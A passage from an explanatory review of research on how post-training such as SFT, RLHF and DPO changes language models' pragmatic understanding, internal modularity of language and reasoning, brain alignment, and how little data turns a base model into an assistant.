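Reinforcement learning then added almost nothing to these scores. The closest comparison is between text-davinci-002 and the model OpenAI built to improve on it, text-davinci-003. They scored 70.6% and 71.2% without examples, and 79.6% and 79.7% with five. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between prompt wordings. Ye and colleagues found the same across nine kinds of language-understanding task, with text-davinci-003 about level with text-davinci-002 on most and worse on two. GPT-4 did much better on implicature,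 but its base model and post-training were both different, so its lead can't be credited to RLHF.

The one exception came when Ruis and colleagues prompted the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Text-davinci-003 then rose to 83.6%, against 80.1% for text-davinci-002, and GPT-4 reached 86.5%, level with the human average. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 had misinterpreted the exchange "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" "You can't rely on it" in all six wordings of the prompt. With it, GPT-4 concluded in five of the six that there is a bus, though not a dependable one. Written reasoning lowered GPT-3's score from 68.7% to 60.3%. It also lowered the score of text-davinci-001, a fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning did not guarantee that a model could benefit from written reasoning.

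### What worked examples supply

Giving GPT-3 five examples raised its score by 11 points and cut its deficit against text-davinci-001 from 14.6 points to 5.8. GPT-3 might have learned something about implicature from the examples, or only that the expected answer was "yes" or "no". To find out, Ruis and colleagues replaced the answers in the examples with random ones. GPT-3 still scored 64.7%, seven points above its result without examples, so most of the benefit came from seeing the format.

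Scores measured without examples can be misleading. Cohere-command scored 60.2% without examples, barely above its base model. Its score rose to 72.8% with one example, and to 72.0% with an example whose answer was random, which could hardly have taught it implicature. Ruis and colleagues suspect that the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" were badly calibrated until an example made the task clear. The same problem may have hidden some of the base models' ability.

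Even with five correctly answered examples, the base models in these two pairs were still about six and ten points behind their fine-tuned versions, and further examples helped most models little. Fine-tuning seems to have given the models of 2022 some skill at the task that a handful of examples did not bring out.

### Open models at three stages of training

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied the same question using models whose training is public. They tested six open models after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO, which let them compare each model with its own earlier versions. They also tested four Qwen3 base models, for a total of 22 when each stage is counted as a separate model.

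They also replaced the yes-or-no question with a harder task. Each item in their dataset, ALTPRAG, describes a situation and gives a remark with two possible replies. The model has to explain what the speaker of one reply intends and why someone might choose it over the other. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and the first asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The second could say that they've been slacking off and need to catch up, or could reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke.

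GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations, and three annotators unanimously approved 650. Yu and colleagues used each approved item twice, once for each reply, for a total of 1,300. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations from 1 to 10 by how well they matched the reference. Models at every stage received the same prompt, designed to make base models respond like assistants.

Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, and DPO models generally scored 8 or more. These averages exclude incoherent answers, which Yu and colleagues describe as common among base models, so the gap a user would notice on a first attempt is probably larger than the scores suggest.

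GPT-4.1 also compared explanations in pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the model from the later stage.

| Model | SFT over base | DPO over SFT | DPO over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The DPO models beat both the base and SFT models every time. SFT usually helped too, but the OLMo-2-32B base model beat its SFT version by 56.7% to 43.2%, even though Yu and colleagues write in their summary that SFT models beat base models at every size. The result is unlikely to be a mistake, because DPO also beat the SFT version more often than it beat the base model, as expected if SFT had made the explanations worse. In both the OLMo-2 and Llama families, SFT added least at the largest size and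 DPO added most. A possible reason is that a strong base model already writes explanations as good as the examples SFT trains it to imitate, while DPO's preference comparisons can still teach it to write better ones.

A smaller experiment in the same paper matters most for the older debate. Yu and colleagues gave recent base models the original yes-or-no test without examples. OLMo-2-7B scored 71.7%, slightly below text-davinci-001's 72.3%, and OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5%. A Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%, higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Next-token prediction had produced much of the ability that seemed to need instruction tuning in 2022.

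The likely cause is more and better pretraining data. Among the base models tested on ALTPRAG, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, while OLMo-2-7B, trained on 4 trillion, scored 6.13. The new data may contain more instructions and dialogue, or even copies of the test, which has been public since 2020. Even very small models learn some pragmatics from text alone. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) reports that models trained on under 100 million tokens do better than those trained on under 10 million, though still worse than children.

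### Does the judge reward style?

The preference for DPO explanations could reflect better understanding or better writing. Preference training teaches models to write answers that people like, and the judge, GPT-4.1, may also rate such answers highly. The reference explanations came from another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore format but did not adjust the scores for length or thoroughness.

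Some of the differences are clearly matters of understanding. In one item, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the two possible replies are "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" and "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now". The OLMo-2-7B base model explained that the second speaker was not necessarily offering to move the ladder, which is wrong. The SFT version avoided this mistake but barely discussed the second reply. The DPO version contrasted the two properly, noting that the second speaker first acknowledges an oversight. This is a better answer because the task asks for a contrast, but it could come from a habit of answering every part of a question rather than from a better grasp of what people mean.

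Another item gives reason to doubt the judge, GPT-4.1. Asked about Chinese food, someone replies "Well, I guess I've survived a couple of meals". The reference explanation describes this as sarcasm. GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's explanation to the SFT model's on the ground that it recognised the humour. But the base model's explanation only describes the reply as a noncommittal way of saving face, and never mentions humour or sarcasm.

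To check GPT-4.1's judgments, two trained annotators rated 150 explanations and compared 150 pairs. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4.1's was about 0.85 for base and SFT models and 0.65 for DPO models, where 1 would mean the same ordering. On the pairs, their agreement with GPT-4.1 beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 when comparing SFT with DPO but only 0.56 when comparing base with SFT, the comparison that produced the odd result for OLMo-2-32B. GPT-4.1's preferences are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to it, but people may share a bias towards fuller answers, so this check can't rule one out.

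A test with fixed answers avoids the problem. Yu and colleagues report the yes-or-no test only for base models, so it can't show whether SFT and DPO improved understanding in the same model families. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) compared base and fine-tuned models on 14 multiple-choice tasks, including sarcasm, indirect answers and unstated assumptions. Fine-tuning clearly helped the smaller models, but larger base models did about as well as their chat versions. For several of these tasks, the comparison used each model's best result across different ways of prompting, with and without examples. This removes much of the advantage that fine-tuning gives an ordinary user. The similar scores therefore suggest that this advantage was most of what fine-tuning added to the large models.

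### Training a model specifically to infer what people mean

Earlier researchers had some success training models on pragmatics. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which DPO on pragmatic data did better than SFT, but its own method aims for the same benefit through prompts based on pragmatic theory, without further training.

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned a prompt of this kind into training data. They asked a model to write short scenes with an implied meaning, a question about each scene and the answer, and kept the half that the same model judged best. They then prompted the model to answer the questions by comparing what the speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. For instance, if Juan were coming to the party, he would have said so. Next, they removed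 this prompt and fine-tuned the model on its own worked answers, so that it would reason this way without being told to. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using the original model to judge whether each answer was right.

The main experiment used a version of Qwen3-14B that had already been through ordinary post-training. It scored 82.7% on the yes-or-no test at the start, 85.2% after SFT and 86.5% after reinforcement learning, which is about the human average. Its ALTPRAG score rose from 7.78 to 8.14. When Park and colleagues replaced the prompt about alternatives with a general request for pragmatic reasoning, the model reached only 84.3% on the yes-or-no test after the same procedure. The training did not make the model worse at general knowledge or mathematics.

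Reinforcement learning's share of the gain is uncertain. The last 1.3 points are smaller than the standard error of the score. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy was 84.2% after SFT and 85.1% after reinforcement learning, a difference that variation between runs could explain. On questions about metonymy, such as working out who "my hired guns" refers to, SFT raised the average from 71.8% to 80.1%, and it was 79.8% after reinforcement learning. An earlier DPO method left Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no score almost unchanged and lowered its accuracy on a broader pragmatics test from 73.4% to 67.5%.

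The main method used no stronger model and no human-labelled pragmatic data. Qwen3 could already write the comparisons when prompted, and the training made it do so by default.

### Reliability, reach, access and mechanism

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists model size, SFT and DPO as predictors of pragmatic competence. This is a fair summary of what predicts reliability, if pretraining data is added. SFT accounts for most of the gains on questions with fixed answers. DPO produced the largest gains in written explanations, where understanding and presentation are hardest to separate.

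Almost no one has tested reach. Repeated sampling can't test it on yes-or-no questions, because a few guesses will almost always include the right answer. ALTPRAG would allow a proper test, in which researchers draw a hundred explanations from a base model and check whether any matches a typical explanation from a DPO model. Without this test, we can't tell from the win rates whether the gains come from sharpening or expansion.

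Much, but not all, of the gap between base and fine-tuned models comes from abilities that base models have but don't show without the right prompt. Adding examples to the prompt closed over half of the gap for GPT-3, but still left Cohere's base model ten points behind. The remaining gap is the best evidence here that post-training added a skill. But the post-training in both cases was supervised fine-tuning, which is still next-token prediction, and newer base models score higher without it. This level of understanding therefore didn't require a second loss function, though it may have required training on the right text.

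None of these studies examined the computation inside a model. Park and colleagues come closest. They found that failures to recognise a speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22 as the model's written reasoning more often compared the speaker's words with what they might have said instead. But written reasoning is part of the model's output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

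## Whether language and other abilities are separate inside the models

Tests of implicature record only a model's answers. Mahowald and colleagues address what happens inside the model, suggesting that it may need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. They base this on the claims that the human brain keeps language apart from other thinking, that next-token prediction is enough for formal competence, and that functional competence stays patchy without further help.

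If RLHF made a model separate its grammar from its reasoning, that separation would count as new by the test of mechanism. But the suggestion that it does this depends on other claims, and some of the evidence for them looks weaker now than it once did.

### Language and thought in the human brain

Brain imaging shows a network of regions, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about someone's state of mind. Other networks handle those tasks. Brain damage provides causal evidence of this separation. People with global aphasia lose almost all their language, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and find their way through complex social situations. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, go on speaking but lose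 knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even in tests that use pictures.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite neuroscientists who think this account relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all. Separation in adults also doesn't mean the abilities develop independently. Mahowald and colleagues themselves point out that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late.

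The distinction between language and other abilities is harder to apply to models, as van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models* (2023). A psychologist can give a person with aphasia a test that involves no words, but a language model receives almost every test of reasoning as text. A correct answer might therefore come from associations between words, and a wrong one from the phrasing of the question. Because test scores alone can't show that a model has two separate competences, there is good reason to examine its internals.

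### Grammar from text alone

The standard test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs of English sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Mahowald and colleagues cite a model that was trained on roughly as much language as a child hears and scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Models also learn some extremely rare constructions. They show some sensitivity to the pattern in "Surprising though I know it may be", which one search found only 58 times in seven billion sentences.

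Models also learn grammar early in pretraining. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the open model OLMo 2 through pretraining and found that the model passed 80% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on false-belief tasks. In these tasks, someone moves an object while another person is away, and the model has to say where the absent person will look for it.

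Language models' mastery of grammar is uneven. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, note that models often score below chance on particular grammatical phenomena even after training on trillions of tokens. To test whether the training text was the cause, they trained small models on 100 million tokens and made 1% of the data synthetic examples of a weak phenomenon. Scores improved substantially on most of the weak phenomena but stayed below chance on one rule about words like "himself". *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) likewise reports higher BLiMP scores when pretraining includes language-learning tasks as well as raw text. Both improvements came from changes to pretraining and involved no human preferences.

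Explaining grammar is a different skill from using it. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, found that two base models could do almost none of the analysis, while their post-trained versions did much better. It concludes that post-training is necessary for expert analysis and adds this ability piece by piece. The base models could still have learned grammar from text, since most fluent speakers can't parse a sentence on paper either. They may also have had the knowledge the analysis requires, because a base model fails the test if it continues the prompt instead of carrying out the task.

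### Is functional competence still patchy?

Mahowald and colleagues listed failures such as GPT-4's mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers and models writing "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." These examples are out of date. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

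Claude models go through extensive post-training, so this result doesn't show that next-token prediction would have been enough for functional competence. But Mahowald and colleagues conceded from the start that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of that competence, because people write down so much of what they know and how they reason. Their claim was about what next-token prediction had achieved by the time they wrote.

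*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its reasoning performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. These tokens work as a cue because of the text that followed them in the training data. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in that data, "Think duck duck goose" became about as effective a prompt for reasoning as the original phrase. The base model therefore already had much of the reasoning ability it seemed to lack, but did not use it without the right cue.

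The evidence on social reasoning is less settled. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* found that OLMo 2's scores on false-belief tests were erratic and, for the cases where a character held a false belief, got worse during training. It cautions against assuming that more tokens will fix this. Newer base models have improved greatly at implicature, though, which also requires some understanding of other people. Post-training clearly makes functional skills more reliable, but the evidence no longer supports a general rule that models can learn grammar from text but need something else to learn to think.

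### Two ways to get separate mechanisms

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish architectural modularity, where engineers join separate components, from emergent modularity, where specialised parts form during training. A language model that translates a question into code and passes the code to a calculator has architectural modularity. Emergent modularity depends on the data, the objective and the design of the network. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, so those subnetworks can specialise.

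They thought building in the separation was perhaps the safer route to humanlike language use, but accepted that a system without modules could in theory behave the same way. The human brain shows that separate mechanisms are one solution, but a very different system may not need them.

An added objective can encourage specialisation. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses a topographic objective, which shapes how a network's units are arranged in space. The trained model developed distinct groups of units that responded more to language, to arithmetic and to stories about other people's beliefs. The preference for belief stories was much weaker than the one for arithmetic (0.15 against 0.54 on a standard scale of selectivity). RLHF rewards only answers, not spatial arrangement, so it would separate abilities only if separation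 helped the model produce better answers.

### Comparing circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that can by itself reproduce nearly all of the model's performance on one task. Researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Its edges carry the output of one node to the input of another.

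To find the circuit for subject–verb agreement, they start with "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They run the model on the correct version but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted version. If the preference for "are" drops, that edge matters. Testing every edge this way would take too long, so Hanna and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and kept adding the most important edges until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They call the share recovered faithfulness:

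F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the score of the whole model, m_∅ is its score when every edge carries corrupted values, and m_C is its score when only the edges outside the circuit carry them. If those scores were 0.8, −0.8 and 0.56, faithfulness would be 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85.

The study covered five base models without instruction tuning, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with two to eight billion parameters. Five of the ten tasks were formal: verb agreement, gendered pronouns, the choice between "ever" and "never", category words ("Roses are a type of flower") and plurals of invented words (one trult, two trults). The five functional tasks were working out who received an object, remembering which box held what, recalling an object's colour, naming a year later than a given one and naming a country's capital. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because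 models were generally poor at it, and studying the circuit for a task that a model fails explains little.

They compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how much of the model's performance on one task can be recovered with the circuit for another. The table gives the medians.

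| Tasks compared | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuit overlap shows hardly any sign of a language network. Circuits for grammar share few edges with circuits for functional tasks, but they share nearly as few with one another. Cross-task faithfulness does separate the two kinds of task. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was even clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole nodes or single neurons instead of edges.

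The measures give different results because overlap counts every shared edge equally, regardless of how much it affects performance. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, so their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Either circuit could do much of the other's task if those 20 edges account for most of the performance, but almost none of it if they contribute little. A difference in size also limits how high the overlap can be. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average and the colour-recall circuit 3.00%, so their overlap would be only about 0.24 even if the first lay entirely inside the second.

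For these reasons cross-task faithfulness is the better guide to shared mechanisms, though a circuit can score well on another task partly because it omits components that work against the right answer. A typical grammar circuit recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another grammar task. The base models seem to have related mechanisms for grammar but no single language module like the one that brain imaging suggests.

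Some of the overlap between formal and functional circuits comes from parts that all the circuits share. Every circuit included all the MLPs. Removing the edges common to all the circuits cut each circuit's size by at least half, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for repeating random tokens had an average overlap of 0.09 with the grammar circuits, so the overlap does not arise simply because the functional tasks are written in English.

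### A clearer division in larger, tuned models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much stronger separation. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they picked out the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

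They then disrupted the neurons for one task while the model did another, by giving them the values they would have had on a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. Formal reasoning raises the same-domain average because it had the largest drop, 32 points, and accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. For social reasoning, the drop was 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it. Language was the most sharply separated, since disrupting its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on everything else. With their language neurons disrupted, models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly.

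Han and colleagues attribute this organisation to next-token prediction. But all six models were also instruction-tuned, so their experiment can't rule out a contribution from post-training. They chose tuned models because these perform the tasks reliably, and relied on earlier findings that tuning leaves circuits largely intact. In GPT-2, their one comparison model, language was separate from the other abilities, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the other models and couldn't do the reasoning tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

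Comparing the weak separation in Hanna and colleagues' base models with the strong separation here also doesn't show that post-training caused the difference, because the studies used models of different sizes, gave them different tasks and measured different parts of the network.

### What post-training changes

Hanna and colleagues expected instruction-tuned models to look much like their base models, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) supports this for grammar. It compared subject–verb agreement circuits in five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, measuring how similar the circuits were across languages. Tuning changed this similarity only modestly and in no consistent direction. This suggests that tuning doesn't reorganise the agreement mechanism much, but it doesn't show whether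 that mechanism moves closer to or further from the mechanisms for reasoning.

Scores on grammar tests don't improve consistently either. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a version of BLiMP for Quebec French, found no decisive advantage from instruction tuning. Some tuned models did slightly better than their base models and others did worse. The most striking drop was in Llama 3.1 70B, which fell from 96.5% to 85.1% on ordinary negation. This may be because tuning overwrote some grammatical knowledge or because the tuning data was mostly English, but one phenomenon in one model is weak evidence of general damage. Together, the results fit the expectation that post-training adds little to formal competence.

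*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on mechanism. Laubrock compared base and post-trained models in six families to find out whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. One test used true and false statements, some of them negated. Using probes, Laubrock could identify almost perfectly whether a statement was true from the internal activity of every model, including the base models. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

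Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34. (Sensitivity measures how well a judge tells two classes apart, whatever the judge's bias towards one answer.)

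Laubrock swapped internal activations between versions of the same model to locate the change in authorship judgments. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the positions after the text, where the question appears, transferred the change from one version to the other, but swapping them at the positions of the text did not. In the two models with public checkpoints for each training stage, the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

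Judged by mechanism, the base models already represented whether a negated statement was true, and post-training connected this to the answer. Post-training also affected earlier steps of processing. In the authorship case, the responsible weights were in early layers. For negated statements, the representation of the statement in the lower layers also contributed to the improvement, strongly in one of the four models that Laubrock traced. These results concern two kinds of judgment and don't show how post-training affects the division between grammar and reasoning.

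### Brain recordings and reading times

Another approach is to test whether post-training makes a model's processing more like a person's. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) gave models the same stories and sentences that people had read or heard in a brain scanner. For each layer of a model, they fitted a linear regression to predict the human language network's responses from the layer's activity, then tested the predictions on held-out recordings. They defined a model's brain alignment as the correlation between predicted and actual responses for its best layer.

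Across 25 models, instruction tuning raised alignment by an average of 6.2%. Training one model on the same examples without the instructions also raised it, but by less. The gain was small in some of the larger models, with LLaMA-13B rising from 0.220 to 0.229 and LLaMA-33B from 0.227 to 0.232. Many of the other models belonged to the T5 family, whose original training already included supervised tasks, so the comparison doesn't always start from a true base model.

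Later studies mostly agree. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models and found higher similarity to brain recordings after alignment training. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 and found the same for instruction tuning. Results are mixed for models that also process images or video. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that tuned video models did about 15% better than untuned multimodal ones. In *Correlating instruction-tuning (in multimodal models) with vision-language processing (in the brain)* (2025), tuned models did only as well as CLIP, an older image-and-text model without instruction tuning.

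Alignment measures how closely a model matches one human brain network. It doesn't test whether the units that process language also do arithmetic, so higher alignment is not evidence that a model has separated language from thought. Alignment seems mainly to reflect formal competence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of 34 checkpoints in which alignment peaked after two to eight billion tokens of pretraining, then levelled off or fell. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that models became better at predicting activity in the left hemisphere than in the right at about the time they began to write well-formed prose, between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Scores on school mathematics and common-sense tests did not jump at the same point.

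By contrast, Aw and colleagues found that brain alignment correlated strongly with world knowledge across models (r = 0.81). But it correlated even more strongly with model size (r = 0.95), and larger models generally know more, so knowledge may not be the cause.

Reading times show no similar benefit. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect, so researchers test how well reading times match a word's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. Using the reading times of 179 people, Aw and colleagues found that tuning left this match unchanged or made it worse in half of their models.

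Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, measured how much surprisal improves a prediction of reading times that already uses word length and frequency. They also tried two measures of the model's uncertainty before it sees the word. They concluded that tuned models often predict reading times worse than base models do, and tuning lowered the scores in 19 of 34 comparisons. With surprisal alone, however, tuning improved the prediction in 8 of 14. Tuning tended to make the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models worse and the Falcon models somewhat better. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF may harm prediction more than supervised fine-tuning does, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

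The results are more consistent after accounting for how well each model predicts text. In 32 of the 34 results, the tuned model predicted reading times worse than expected of a base model that predicts text equally well. Among large base models, those that predict text better tend to predict reading times worse, perhaps because they anticipate words that would surprise a person. Tuned models usually predicted the text worse than their base versions, so this trend alone would have made them better at predicting reading times.

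Training on human data can make a model's surprisal a better predictor of human reading times if the objective targets this. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 with such an objective, adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The models predicted reading times better on text held back from training, but became worse at next-word prediction and other language tasks. RLHF uses a different kind of human data, judgments of finished answers, and there is no obvious reason why training on those should improve the prediction of reading times.

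### The comparison still to be made

No published study seems to have measured the separation between formal and functional mechanisms in the same model before and after post-training. The experiment looks feasible. OLMo 2 has public versions after pretraining, SFT and DPO, and the one with seven billion parameters is small enough for the circuit method that Hanna and colleagues used. Researchers would choose formal and functional tasks that every version can do and give each version identical prompts. At each stage they would find circuits of equal size and calculate

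S = (average cross-task faithfulness within each group) − (average between the groups)

Based on the medians for Hanna and colleagues' base models, S is roughly 0.1. If S rose during SFT, next-token prediction on selected answers would be enough to increase the separation. If it rose only during DPO, the increase would be due to training on preferences. Because any further training might shift the circuits, researchers should also train a control model on ordinary text for the same number of updates. They should repeat the circuit search on fresh examples to learn how much S varies by chance.

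A second measurement would test whether the mechanism had changed. The researchers would run the edges of each base-model circuit in the post-trained model. If these edges still recovered about 85% of the post-trained model's performance, post-training would have kept the old circuit, even if it had made the answers more reliable. If functional scores rose while S stayed the same, the model would have gained functional competence without separating it further from language, which would weaken Mahowald and colleagues' reason for wanting modular models.

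## How little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant

Researchers have measured how much help a base model needs before it behaves like an assistant. Many of their experiments respond to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of them to show and in what format. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to what its users want. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

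### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in one style. The researchers then fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on these examples, using the ordinary next-token loss and no preference data.

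Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's RLHF model text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. The quality of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, filtering the answers for quality and style raised the model's average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

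All of this evidence, however, rests on how highly people or other models rated the answers. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a post on an online forum, objected that the hypothesis was vague and that Zhou and colleagues had reported no benchmark tests. An assistant can give pleasant advice about a trip to Paris without being able to do much mathematics, and 1,000 examples might be enough for travel advice but not for mathematics.

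### A prompt in place of training

If post-training mostly changes style, a base model and its chat version should differ mainly in their stylistic word choices. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having chat models write answers and comparing each token with what the base model would have predicted given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or openings of refusals.

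These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because at every position the base model is given the chat model's earlier words. An opening like "Thank you for asking! The" may be enough to make it start answering. A few different choices can also matter a great deal, just as a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time and still lose. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% comes to about 16 tokens.

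Lin and colleagues therefore tried to get the same behaviour without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, made up of a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers. The examples acknowledge the question, list numbered points and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's RLHF version. Llama 2 7B went from 2.90 to 4.33, against 4.47 for its RLHF version. Lin and colleagues cautioned that coding, mathematics and acting as an agent might still need training.

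The prompt was a weaker substitute for fine-tuning on a more demanding test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 gives a score out of ten to a model's answers to a question and a follow-up. Llama 3 70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on the first question but only 5.09 on the follow-up, while Meta's fine-tuned version scored 8.96 and 8.51. This was partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Adding examples with follow-ups raised the second score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, about halfway to the fine-tuned model's 7.73.

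Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first question, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Fine-tuned models did about equally well whatever the settings, so part of the benefit of fine-tuning is that users don't have to choose the settings carefully.

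### Answers without instructions

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only the answers from the LIMA dataset, leaving the instructions blank, so the training data didn't show how answers relate to requests. They call this method response tuning. In an automatic evaluation, the model's answers beat those of a model trained on the full pairs 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model beat the model trained on full pairs only 2.4% of the time.

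An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got similar results with four newer models and human judges. The judges accepted 87% of answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained only on LIMA's answers, 93% from one trained on the request-answer pairs and about 5% from the base model. The researchers then added refusals to the training data that explained which kinds of request the assistant declines, again without showing any requests. The model refused harmful requests nearly as often as one trained on pairs, without refusing noticeably more harmless ones. It must already have been able to recognise which requests the explanations applied to.

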